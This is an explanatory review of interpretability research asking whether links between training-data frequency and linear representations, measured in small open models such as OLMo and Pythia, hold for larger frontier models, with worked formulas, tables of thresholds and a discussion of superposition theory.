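# Do findings about how training data shapes representations in small open models hold for frontier models?

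## What is being asked, and which models can answer it

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text using a very large collection of text, the training corpus. How often something appears in the corpus affects which facts about it the model can reproduce and how the model stores them. Researchers can study this effect directly in OLMo-7B, a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), published the corpus along with the model. Anyone with enough computing power can count how often "France" and "Paris" appear together in the corpus, then run the model on "France" and trace how its internal state leads to "Paris".

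*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) covers 25 kinds of fact, with about 10,000 names in all. For example, the researchers tested whether one simple rule takes the model from any country to its capital. These rules worked best for the kinds of fact whose paired names often appear in the same stretch of training text.

Outsiders cannot repeat this on most frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their leading models for download or disclose the training data. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* contrasts this practice with fuller releases elsewhere. "France" and "Paris" surely occur together in those companies' training data too, but outsiders cannot tell how often. If the small-model findings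 still apply, outsiders could use public web text to estimate which facts a closed model holds in a simple form that people can inspect and edit. Otherwise, much careful research describes little beyond small models.

### Training, tokens and representations

A model works on tokens, which are whole common words, pieces of rarer ones, and punctuation marks. A program called the tokenizer, which developers fix before training, splits text into tokens. Many tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for two models the company released for download. A frequent name like "Paris" is often a single token, while the name of a village may take four or five.

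Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The network receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the token that came next more probable. Post-training follows and includes instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm favours the attempts that score well. Many developers now add a stage between the two, called mid-training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi, describes all three stages. Its largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Post-training consisted of reinforcement learning in five separate domains, then a last round of imitation.

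Each layer of the network holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations. In the seven-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, the list has 4,096 numbers. It can be treated as a vector, or a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A representation is the vector a model uses to encode a word, fact or concept. Embeddings are the starting vectors, one for each entry in the vocabulary.

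Directions in this space can carry meaning. In older systems that gave each word one fixed vector, researchers found that subtracting the vector for "France" from that for "Paris" and adding "Spain" landed close to "Madrid". Merullo and colleagues looked for a similar regularity in modern models. Let *s* be the vector for a country partway through the network, and *o* the vector from which the model reads off its answer. They fitted a matrix *W* and an offset *b* such that

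*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

for all the countries at once. The computation between the two points is far from linear, so nothing guarantees that a good fit exists, and for some kinds of fact it does not.

That approach requires researchers to pick the relation beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation vector *h* as a sum of a few directions out of a long list:

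*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a direction and each *f* is its strength, and the training penalises having more than a handful of nonzero strengths. The list usually has many more directions than the space has dimensions, so the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Each direction is an SAE feature, and a good one responds to something a person can name, such as French cities. Researchers can measure how often a feature is active in any model whose activations they can read. To relate that to how often French cities appear in the training text, they again need access to the corpus.

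### Three levels of access

An open-data model comes with its weights (the trained parameters) and its training corpus. An open-weight model comes with the weights alone, and outsiders can reach a closed model only through an interface. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI specifies the architecture down to the number of attention heads per layer but describes the data in only a few sentences, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, filtered for harmful content, with a cutoff of June 2024. When OpenAI released the weights in August 2025, Fortune (2025) noted that the training data of the company's most advanced models remained undisclosed.

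| Measurement | Open-data model | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus counts | Yes | No | No |
| Training checkpoints (saved copies from partway through) | Usually | Seldom | No |
| Activations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Embeddings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Output probabilities | Yes, for every token | Yes, for every token | Partial, where the interface returns any |
| Text of answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

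The boundaries between the categories are a little less sharp than the table shows. VentureBeat reported that the AI laboratory Arcee released its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large along with a copy from before instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, so researchers can compare a large model before and after those stages. OpenAI publishes its tokenizer, and the gpt-oss vocabulary extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, so researchers can inspect that part of those two models even though their weights are not public.

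The first row is the hard one because outside researchers don't have the training corpus, and without it they can't get an exact count, however much computing power they have. They can instead count in a public collection, called a proxy corpus, and hope that France and Paris are about as frequent there, relative to everything else, as they are in the training corpus.

### Open-data models, from Pythia to K2-Horizon

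Much of the work on training data and model internals uses Pythia, a suite of models from the research group EleutherAI in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) explain in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* that Pythia is useful because every model saw the same data in the same order, and that order is public. A study can therefore compare model sizes while holding the training data constant, but only up to 12 billion parameters.

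Pythia's dominance has a second drawback. According to Biderman and colleagues, the only published suites with fully public data in 2023 were Pythia, EleutherAI's earlier GPT-Neo line and Cerebras-GPT, all trained on the Pile. So a pattern that appears in all three families has so far been shown on only one corpus. OLMo is valuable partly because it has its own corpus, Dolma.

Ai2 has since released both larger and smaller models. *Olmo 3*, released in November 2025, includes a model of 32 billion parameters, and Ai2 advertises it with "full traceability back to training data". Olmicro followed a year later, with five models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and checkpoints from throughout training. Ai2 presents Olmicro as filling a gap left by Pythia, because language models have changed a great deal since 2023. Olmicro gives researchers more up-to-date small models, but it does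 not narrow the size gap between open models and frontier models.

There are few models to choose from above 32 billion parameters. The August 2026 edition of the European Open Source AI Index lists the Swiss AI Initiative's 70-billion-parameter Apertus, but the listing does not establish how much of the training corpus outsiders can search, so that would need checking first. IFM released *K2-V2* (2025), which its developers call the strongest fully open model of its day and compare with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Its successor, K2-Horizon, reaches 375 billion parameters, about thirty times the size of the largest Pythia model.

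| Models | Parameters | Training text | What outsiders can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | The Pile | The whole corpus, in training order |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | The Pile | The whole corpus, without the exact batches |
| OLMo (2024 versions) | 1 and 7 billion | Dolma, about 2 trillion tokens | The whole corpus, batch by batch |
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion (largest) | Ai2's own release | Ai2 promises traceability to the data |
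| K2-V2 | About 70 billion | TxT360 | IFM describes the model as fully open |
| K2-Horizon | 0.9 to 375 billion | 5 to 22 trillion tokens of pretraining | 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data; later stages only as code |

K2-Horizon became searchable later than its announcement suggested. On 3 September 2026, MBZUAI (2026), the university that houses IFM, announced that every model came with its training data. At the time, IFM's model card, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, still listed the data and intermediate checkpoints as forthcoming. The November technical report lists both, with 380 checkpoints across the six models.

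Even so, a complete count would take some work to assemble. The K2 Team releases the programs that produced its mid-training and post-training data, rather than the data itself. Much of these programs' output is sampled from a language model, so rerunning them would produce similar but not identical text, and counts for those stages would be estimates. The pretraining mixture also draws on public datasets and on multilingual corpora in 17 languages, which the list of five released datasets does not itemise.

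The amount of computing is manageable. Merullo and colleagues searched Dolma for their 10,000 terms in about a day on 900 processors, counting a co-occurrence whenever two terms fell in the same training sequence. If the work grows in proportion to the text, the same search over 22 trillion tokens would take about eleven days on those machines. Counting by whole document is easier and needs no record of the training batches. For OLMo, it gave figures very close to those from the exact method, though slightly higher.

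Whether K2-Horizon counts as a frontier model depends on the test. On Toolathlon-Verified, which measures the use of software tools, IFM's card reports that the largest K2-Horizon model scores 65.3%, between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (64.8% and 67.5%). On factual accuracy, the measure closest to the France and Paris example, the card reports 23% for the same model and 40% to 45% for the three closed models in the comparison. The largest model with a public corpus therefore trails the closed models most clearly on factual accuracy, which frequency counts are supposed to explain.

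### Four meanings of "transfer"

Someone who says that a small-model finding transfers to frontier models may be making any of four claims, which need different evidence. One example of such a finding is a frequency threshold, the count above which a kind of fact reliably has a linear representation.

*The same number holds.* If 1,000 co-occurrences are enough in OLMo-7B, they are also enough in a frontier model. This is the strongest claim, and it already looks doubtful among small models, since Merullo and colleagues found thresholds of roughly 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 co-occurrences in the three they compared.

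*The same formula holds with new constants.* If, for illustration, the threshold *T* falls with the number of parameters *N* as *T* = *aN*⁻ᵇ, large models might follow the same formula with different values of *a* and *b*. Those values would have to be refitted on large models whose counts are known, and we lack data for such models.

*Only the direction of the effect holds.* More frequent facts have cleaner linear representations, but how much cleaner is unknown. A rough ranking of facts by frequency is enough to test this, so a proxy corpus may be sufficient.

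*Only the measuring method carries over from small models to frontier models.* Researchers can fit a linear map in any model whose activations they can read, and the fit means the same thing in each, but the result could be the opposite of what small models show.

The first three claims differ in strength. If a number holds for a frontier model, so does its formula, and if a formula holds, so does the direction of the effect. The method is separate because a linear map cannot be used through a closed interface, even though the effect it would have measured may still be present.

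### What else changes as models grow

Frontier models differ from Pythia in much more than parameter count, and each of the other differences could stop a finding from holding or produce a false one.

The most obvious difference is the amount of training text. OLMo's corpus had about 2 trillion tokens. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion, and four of the K2-Horizon models were trained on 22 trillion. If the mixture of text stayed the same, a pair of names that co-occurs 500 times in 2 trillion tokens would co-occur 5,500 times in 22 trillion. It would pass every threshold just mentioned without being any more common relative to other text. Training sequences are also longer, at 8,192 tokens in K2-Horizon's pretraining compared with 2,048 in Pythia. Two names 5,000 tokens apart can share a sequence in K2-Horizon but not in Pythia, so co-occurrence counts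 for the two do not measure quite the same thing.

Training mixtures do change, however. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's training tokens are synthetic (written by other models), and nearly 17% of the corpus is worked solutions with explicit reasoning. A trillion tokens of worked mathematics may hardly change the count for France and Paris. Synthetic text also reflects the tendencies of the model that wrote it, so the frequencies in that model's own training corpus indirectly affect the new corpus, and no search of the new corpus can separate them out.

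A model's size can be ambiguous, depending on its architecture. A dense model uses every parameter to process each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. K2-Horizon's largest model has 192 experts in most layers and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always on, so 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters are active at a time. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and activates 32 billion. It is unclear which of the two figures to use in a formula fitted on dense models. It is also unclear whether one linear map would still work for every country if the router sends "France" and "Chad" to different experts.

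Post-training is another difference, since Pythia's standard models had none. Kimi K2's developers describe several stages of it, including large-scale synthetic data for tasks that use tools, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning similar to that behind its o3 model. Pretraining and post-training also overlap more than they used to. The K2 Team puts instruction-style data into pretraining and conversations into mid-training, so a copy saved before post-training has already been trained on a fair amount of what post-training used to supply.

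In most comparisons between a small open model and a large one, all of these change at once. K2-Horizon allows a few cleaner comparisons. Its 7-billion and 32-billion models are both dense and saw identical batches of data throughout pretraining, so a difference between them points to size or to the training settings that the K2 Team adjusted along with size. The 375-billion model can't be compared as cleanly with either, because it has a sparse architecture and saw about 15 trillion tokens instead of 22 trillion, in a mixture that the team changed partway through. If a threshold moved between the 32-billion and the 375-billion model, any of these differences could be the reason.

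## How often a fact appears and how small open models represent it

Researchers linked word counts in training data to models' answers before they linked them to anything inside the models. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, tested whether language models handle rare numbers as well as common ones. One task was converting units of time, where the same multiplication works for any number. According to the preprint, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), accuracy still rose with the frequency of the terms in the training text. GPT-J did better on frequent terms than on rare ones, and adding worked examples to the prompt usually widened the gap. Two smaller GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, could solve only the frequent cases.

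These experiments test what a model answers. Merullo and colleagues asked whether frequency also predicts how a model stores a fact, which required a way to measure storage.

### Fitting a linear map to a relation

They took their method from Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. Consider the fact that Miles Davis played the trumpet. The prompt gives a few examples of musicians and instruments, then ends with "Miles Davis plays the". As with countries and capitals, the map runs from *s* to *o*. Here *s* comes from a middle layer at the last token of "Miles Davis", and *o* from the final layer at the end of the prompt, where the model produces "trumpet". Everything the network computes between these points, given the surrounding text *c*, is a function *F*:

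*o* = *F*(*s*, *c*)

Close to any one musician *s*ᵢ, a straight-line approximation to *F* works:

*F*(*s*, *c*) ≈ *F*(*s*ᵢ, *c*) + *J*ᵢ(*s* − *s*ᵢ)

Here *J*ᵢ is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each number in *o* moves when each number in *s* changes slightly. Averaging over eight musicians, each with their own prompt, gives the linear relational embedding (LRE):

*F*(*s*, *c*) ≈ *Ws* + *b*, where *W* = mean of *J*ᵢ and *b* = mean of [*F*(*s*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ) − *J*ᵢ*s*ᵢ]

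Hernandez and colleagues tried this method on 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J. In 48% of the relations, it reproduced the model's answers for a majority of subjects. It did much worse when they applied it to the starting embedding of a name, before the early layers had added information about the person.

Two scores measure how good a map is. *Faithfulness* is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same top answer, whether or not that answer is right. For Carol Jantsch, who plays the tuba, the test is whether *Ws* + *b* leads to the same word as the complete network. (The raw map tends to underestimate the size of the change, so the researchers first multiply *W* by a constant, β.)

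*Causality* tests whether the map can steer the model. Suppose the researchers want GPT-J to answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. They take the output vector *o*′ from a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and use the map in reverse to work out how the representation of Miles Davis would have to change:

*s*(edited) = *s* + *W*⁺(*o*′ − *o*)

*W*⁺ is an approximate inverse of *W* that leaves out its weakest directions. The edited vector replaces the original, and the remaining layers run as usual. The edit succeeds if the model then answers "guitar". The causality score is the share of these edits that succeed.

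Merullo and colleagues rely mainly on causality because faithfulness can be misleading early in training. A half-trained model may give the same word for every musician, and a map that always produces that word will match the model perfectly.

### Counts and causality in three models

Merullo and colleagues dropped one of their 25 relations, between landmarks and continents, because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. They fitted an LRE to each of the other 24 at eight checkpoints of OLMo, from 41 billion training tokens to about 2 trillion. They used the same eight examples per relation at every checkpoint, including any that the model got wrong. Hernandez and colleagues had used only examples that the model got right, but dropping that requirement made little difference.

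The OLMo counts come from searching its corpus batch by batch, so each checkpoint has a separate count. GPT-J has only document counts for the whole Pile. Both sets of counts were averaged over all the pairs in a relation, so the results describe relations, such as countries and their capitals, and do not give a threshold for a single pair, such as France and Paris.

Causality correlated more strongly with the average co-occurrence count (0.82) than with how often the subjects (0.66) or the objects (0.59) appeared. How often the text mentions a country and its capital together therefore predicts a linear representation better than how often it mentions either one.

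Merullo and colleagues treat a causality score above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear. Each model had a count above which relations reached that score on average:

| Model | Corpus | Unit searched | Average co-occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dolma | Training sequence | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | The Pile | Whole document | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | Dolma | Training sequence | About 4,000 |

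The point in training when a relation passed this count did not seem to matter in the OLMo models. The first checkpoint comes after 41 billion tokens, only about 2% of the training text, yet relations that were already frequent enough had good linear maps by then. At a steady rate, a pair that co-occurs 1,000 times by that checkpoint would reach nearly 50,000 by the end of training, while a pair that finishes at 1,000 would have only about 20 at the checkpoint. If the threshold holds throughout training, the most common relations become linear very early and others much later, without any general change in the model.

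The study's abstract says that linear representations form consistently "but not exclusively" above the threshold, while its conclusion says that relations below the threshold will not have them. The abstract's weaker claim is safer, because linear representations may sometimes form at counts too low to produce them reliably.

OLMo-7B needed about a quarter as many co-occurrences as OLMo-1B, so thresholds may fall with size, but Merullo and colleagues say they cannot conclude this from three models. GPT-J also complicates the comparison because it is nearly as large as OLMo-7B but has twice the threshold. Counting by document inflates the counts by only about 6% in OLMo, so most of that difference must come from something else, such as the corpus or the training recipe.

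### Constellations and other exceptions

With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time. But the causality score for this relation was only 44%, and stars and their constellations co-occurred an average of 21 times in all of Dolma. The model had learned these facts without storing them in a form that one linear map could capture. The relation between products and the companies that make them shows a similar gap between accuracy and causality, and its pairs also co-occur rarely.

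Hernandez and colleagues had already seen this in GPT-J. They tested their maps only on facts that the model answered correctly, and the map from companies to their chief executives still failed, so the failure cannot be explained by facts missing from the model.

These exceptions matter because accuracy and causality usually rise together. In the final OLMo models they differ by 11 percentage points on average, so for most relations it is hard to tell whether frequency produces a linear representation directly or produces knowledge, which then leads to the linear form. Merullo and colleagues also found the opposite case, in which the relation between countries and their foods had a causality score of 65% at one point in training but an accuracy of only 42%. A usable linear map can therefore exist before the model answers reliably, and a correct answer from a frontier model is poor evidence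 that such a map exists.

The link with frequency is weaker outside factual relations. On eight commonsense relations, the correlation between co-occurrence and causality fell to 0.42. The way co-occurrence was counted may explain the drop. A model can learn what historians do from text that never uses the phrase "researching history", so counting that phrase alongside "historian" misses much of the relevant text.

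### What the linear maps pick up

A correlation across 24 relations leaves room for other explanations, because relations differ in much more than frequency. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) could predict which relations would have faithful linear maps without looking at the relation. They gave the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 prompts such as "France is known for" and used an averaged Jacobian to rank the words that France's representation made likely. They then checked how high each relation's answer ranked. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness.

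This could be the mechanism behind the frequency effect. If Paris often appears near France in the training text, it may become a prominent part of how the model represents France, and a linear map can then recover it easily. But prominence could also have sources that a co-occurrence count misses. Rohweder and colleagues also estimated how likely the model was to produce each answer in generic contexts, and that likelihood had almost no relation to faithfulness (−0.11). Merullo and colleagues' figure for object counts was much higher, at 0.59. This difference is a reason to be cautious about the effect of object frequency, but it is not a failed replication, because the two studies used different models and measured both frequency and linearity differently.

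The number of possible answers also affects the scores. The map from first names to genders was 29 percentage points more faithful than Rohweder and colleagues' ranking predicted, probably because there were only two possible answers. Both scores also check only the first token of an answer, which was "University" for 54 of the 91 people in their university data. A map can match that token without carrying any information about which university someone attended.

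Each map may also cover more than one relation. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and found that the maps extract broad properties that recur across relations. A map from countries to capitals might partly pick out whatever is associated with a country, in which case sentences about French food or French companies could help form it. The count for France and Paris would then be a good but incomplete measure of the relevant text.

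### Experiments that change the frequencies

Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because they could not afford to train more models on altered text. Several later experiments did alter the text, but none measured LREs afterwards.

In the closest study, *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) went back to early checkpoints of the one- and seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. They identified facts that the model had just learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and found the documents in the preceding stretch of training that mentioned both names. They replaced those documents with unrelated ones and repeated that stretch, running each condition five times.

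Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, while accuracy on other facts hardly changed. But the model still scored 31 to 67 percentage points higher, depending on the model and checkpoint, than a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation. The learning disappeared only when the researchers removed every document that mentioned *either* name, which meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. In the reverse experiment, they moved documents with both names to an earlier point in training, and the model learned more of the facts early.

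Co-occurrence therefore causes some of the learning, but not all of it. The experiment may understate its contribution, because the researchers changed only one short stretch of training and left earlier co-occurrences in place. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that early in training a model's internal state can contain information that its outputs do not yet show. Some of the facts that Nadkarni and colleagues classed as newly learned may therefore have been inside the model already. This problem affects Merullo and colleagues' earliest checkpoint less, because it comes about 2% of the way through training, after the period (0.4% to 1.1%) in which the output layer reorganised in the Pythia models that He and colleagues studied.

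Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, changed how often entities appeared in the data from the beginning of training. They trained models of 163 million parameters on a mixture of ordinary text and made-up comparisons, such as which of two countries is larger. A few countries dominate ordinary text. The OLMo 2 corpus, for example, mentions China 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. Models trained on text like this at first chose whichever country had appeared more often. When the researchers selected text that mentioned all countries about equally, this early tendency was much weaker, and the models learned to compare the countries correctly sooner.

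That is good evidence that frequency causes the habit, but to even out the counts, Chan and colleagues had to choose different documents, which changed the topics as well as the frequencies. They also saw the early preference for frequent names in OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, but they could only observe it there.

Grammar is another example. English speakers say "donated the books to the library" but avoid "donated the library the books". In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) changed how often these kinds of competing forms appeared in fine-tuning text, and the model's preferences moved in the direction they had predicted.

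Raw counts don't capture how a text states a fact. Merullo and colleagues speculated that this has little effect on linear representations, but *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt it. The study taught new facts to two Qwen3 models, of four and eight billion parameters, training some versions on the same sentence repeatedly and others on restatements, questions and implications of the fact. Varied text made the knowledge easier to use. After training on repeated sentences, the models scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking. The gap appeared on questions that required applying a fact or combining it with others.

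When a fact appears in training may also matter. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks mentions of people, places and things through the training of a one-billion-parameter model, reports that frequency alone does not determine which facts the model learns and forgets. The paper measures whether the model answers questions correctly, so its result does not directly contradict Merullo and colleagues' finding that timing makes no difference to linear maps.

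The experiments support a causal effect of frequency on what small models answer, but for linear representations the causal claim is still a plausible extrapolation. The constellations would be a good way to test it, because OLMo-7B already gets most of them right. Rohweder and colleagues' version of the data has 361 stars, so raising the average number of co-occurrences from 21 to 1,000 would take roughly 350,000 extra sequences. Even at 4,000 tokens each, that is less than a tenth of a percent of Dolma. The new text would have to vary its wording, and a control model would need the same amount of unrelated text. If causality then rose from 44% to above 90% in the model trained on the new text but not in the control, the improvement could hardly come just from learning more of the answers.

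## What theory predicts when a model grows

Merullo and colleagues measured their thresholds in models of one to seven billion parameters, so any estimate for a closed frontier model depends on a theory of why frequency matters. If it matters because a model has limited space for facts, thresholds should fall as that space grows. If the statistics of text determine how a model arranges its concepts, the arrangement should stay much the same at any size. A more ambitious proposal is that large models converge on one shared way of representing the world.

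### Signal and interference

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, use superposition, the overlap between stored concepts, to explain why models fail to recall rare facts. Let *v*ᵢ be the vector for concept *i*, in a space with *N* effective dimensions. Reading out the concept gives

*r*ᵢ = ⟨*v*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ⟩ + Σ ⟨*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ⟩

where the sum runs over every other concept *j*. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is zero for vectors at right angles and grows as they point more nearly the same way. The first term is the signal and the sum is interference. Reading out "France" also picks up a little of every other concept whose direction is slightly similar.

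Two vectors of length 1 with random directions in *N* dimensions have an average squared inner product of 1/*N*, so a typical overlap is about 1/√*N*. The overlap is about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000.

Smith and colleagues then assume that the signal grows with a concept's frequency *f* as *f*^β. If β were 0.5, for example, doubling the signal would take four times as many mentions. A concept is retrievable when its signal exceeds the interference:

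*f*^β > *c*/√*N*

with *c* a constant. Raising both sides to the power 1/β gives the smallest frequency that works, which is the threshold *T*:

*T* ∝ *N*^(−1/(2β))

The threshold falls fastest when β is small. Extra mentions then add little signal, so even a slight drop in interference makes up for many missing mentions.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied interference in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* by training a very simple network to compress a long list of features into *m* numbers and then reconstruct the list. Some features appeared far more often than others, and a training setting called weight decay controlled how much the features overlapped. The network kept only the most common features when there was little overlap. With heavy overlap, it kept nearly all of them with slight distortion, and its error fell as 1/*m* for a wide range of frequency patterns.

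Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of open models, including Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary entry as a feature and measured overlaps in the output layer, which turns the final vector into token probabilities. The average squared overlap was roughly inversely proportional to the model's width, the number of dimensions in each activation vector. That matches the 1/√*N* rule if *N* is the width. They inferred from Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, that the parameter count *P* grows as width to the power 2.52, so width grows as about *P*^0.4.

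This supports the interference half of the argument better than the signal half. Vocabulary entries are not facts, and nobody has measured β directly. In Liu and colleagues' simple network, the lengths of the feature vectors fell into two groups, just below 1 for rarer features and above 1 for the most common, rather than rising smoothly with frequency. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that the 1/*m* prediction assumes the learned directions spread evenly through the space, and that its numerical support comes from the simple network. Smith and colleagues call their account "superposition-inspired" rather than a derivation, and say that their data cannot test its power laws separately.

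### From 4,000 co-occurrences to 40

The formula needs two thresholds to fix its unknowns, and the two OLMo models supply them: about 4,000 co-occurrences at one billion parameters and about 1,000 at seven billion. With *N* growing as *P*^0.4, the threshold falls as *P*^(−0.2/β), so

4,000 / 1,000 = 7^(0.2/β)

0.2/β = ln 4 / ln 7 ≈ 0.71, which gives β ≈ 0.28

A model with 700 billion parameters is 100 times the size of the larger OLMo, and the same curve gives

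*T* ≈ 1,000 × 100^(−0.71) ≈ 38

If that were right, nearly every fact in an encyclopedia might have a clean linear representation in a frontier model. Stars and their constellations co-occur 21 times on average in OLMo's corpus, so they would pass the threshold in a corpus eleven times as long with the same mix of text.

But a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit any two points exactly, so the good fit is no evidence for the formula. GPT-J, with six billion parameters, is a small check on it, and the curve predicts a threshold of about 1,100 co-occurrences where Merullo and colleagues found about 2,000. A curve through GPT-J and OLMo-7B instead would predict an absurd threshold of about a millionth of a co-occurrence at 700 billion parameters, because the threshold halves between six and seven billion.

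| How the curve is drawn | Threshold at 70 billion parameters | Threshold at 700 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Through OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B | 190 | 38 |
| Through OLMo-1B and GPT-J | 770 | 320 |
| Through the OLMo models, if each threshold is off by up to 25% | 80 to 440 | 8 to 160 |
| Through the OLMo models, with no gain in *N* beyond 70 billion | 190 | 190 |

The smaller OLMo model is the July 2024 version and the larger one is the April 2024 version, so a change in the training recipe, rather than size, could account for part of the gap.

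The last row of the table reflects a warning from Liu and colleagues that developers seem to have grown their models between 70 and 700 billion parameters mainly by adding layers rather than width. If so, and if *N* is the width, interference would stop falling at about the size where frontier models begin. Smith and colleagues think that depth probably adds capacity too, which would make the exponent of 0.4 an underestimate. Changing the exponent doesn't fix the extrapolation, though. It changes the estimate of β but not the figure of 38, because the two OLMo thresholds already determine how fast *T* falls with *P*.

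A single interference level of 1/√*N* is a simplification. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider a model with *m* possible features, of which at most *k* are active at once. In the worst case, the interference from all *k* adds up. They prove that about *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough to read every feature with a linear probe, and that nearly that many are necessary. So if a larger model has twice as many features active at a time, it needs about four times the width to keep the threshold the same. If the width did not increase and β were 0.28, the threshold would rise about twelvefold.

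Garg and colleagues' result also reveals a gap between the theory and the measurements. If a model can decode its features by a nonlinear method, the width it needs grows only in proportion to *k*. A model might therefore be wide enough to store and use a fact but not to make it linearly readable. Smith and colleagues' condition concerns whether a model can recall a fact, whereas Merullo and colleagues' thresholds concern whether one linear map works across a relation. OLMo-7B mostly recalls constellations correctly without a good linear map, so accurate recall does not require one. The superposition argument is a decent reason to expect thresholds to fall as models grow, but the figure of 40 has almost no support.

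### Geometry from the statistics of text

Superposition concerns how clearly a model stores each concept. Other theorists have looked to the training text to explain why concepts are positioned as they are relative to one another.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, begin with word embedding models, which learn one fixed vector per word using nothing except which words appear near each other. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that words *i* and *j* appear together, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ their separate probabilities. These models approximately factorise a table whose entries are

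*M*ᵢⱼ ≈ log [*P*ᵢⱼ / (*P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)]

This quantity is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). It is zero when two words appear together as often as they would by chance, and positive when they appear together more often.

Now take the months. In ordinary text, how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are, so January and March behave like July and September. Each row of the table then repeats the row above, shifted by one place. The main components of any table with that pattern are waves running round the year. The slowest wave comes as a cosine and a sine, which gives month *t* the coordinates

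(*a* cos(2π*t*/12), *a* sin(2π*t*/12))

and those twelve points lie on a circle. Faster and weaker waves add ripples. The same reasoning gives an open curve for historical years, which don't wrap round, and a rough map for the American states.

In this theory, model size is the number of dimensions available. A narrow model keeps only the strongest waves and a wider one adds finer ones, so growth should sharpen the circle without changing its basic shape.

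Karkada and colleagues estimated the statistics from Wikipedia and compared the predicted shapes with the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter open-weight model from Google. The months formed a circle and the years a curve, as predicted. The team did not need Gemma's own training data, which is encouraging for the use of proxy corpora. But the test was lenient, because almost any large collection of English would show the same pattern for months. Gemma 2 2B was also the only large language model they tested (the other neural model was a 308-million-parameter text encoder), so the evidence covers only models much smaller than those at the frontier.

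In another experiment they set every month–month entry to its chance value, which erased the information about which months appear together. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "hurricane" also follow the seasons, and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months. Nadkarni and colleagues' result for OLMo 2 fits the same explanation, since much of the learning remained when they removed every document naming both halves of a fact. How often two words appear together may matter less than the many other words that point to the same connection.

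Linear directions have a statistical explanation as well. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, start from how a model turns vectors into probabilities. If *f*(*x*) is the vector for a context *x* and *g*(*y*) the output vector for a token *y*, then

*f*(*x*) · [*g*(king) − *g*(queen)] = log [*p*(king | *x*) / *p*(queen | *x*)]

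The right-hand side is the log-odds of "king" against "queen". Suppose "man" against "woman" has the same log-odds as "king" against "queen" in every context that leaves gender open. Then king minus queen and man minus woman have the same inner product with each of those context vectors. The two differences must therefore be parallel within the space the context vectors span, so gender has a single direction there.

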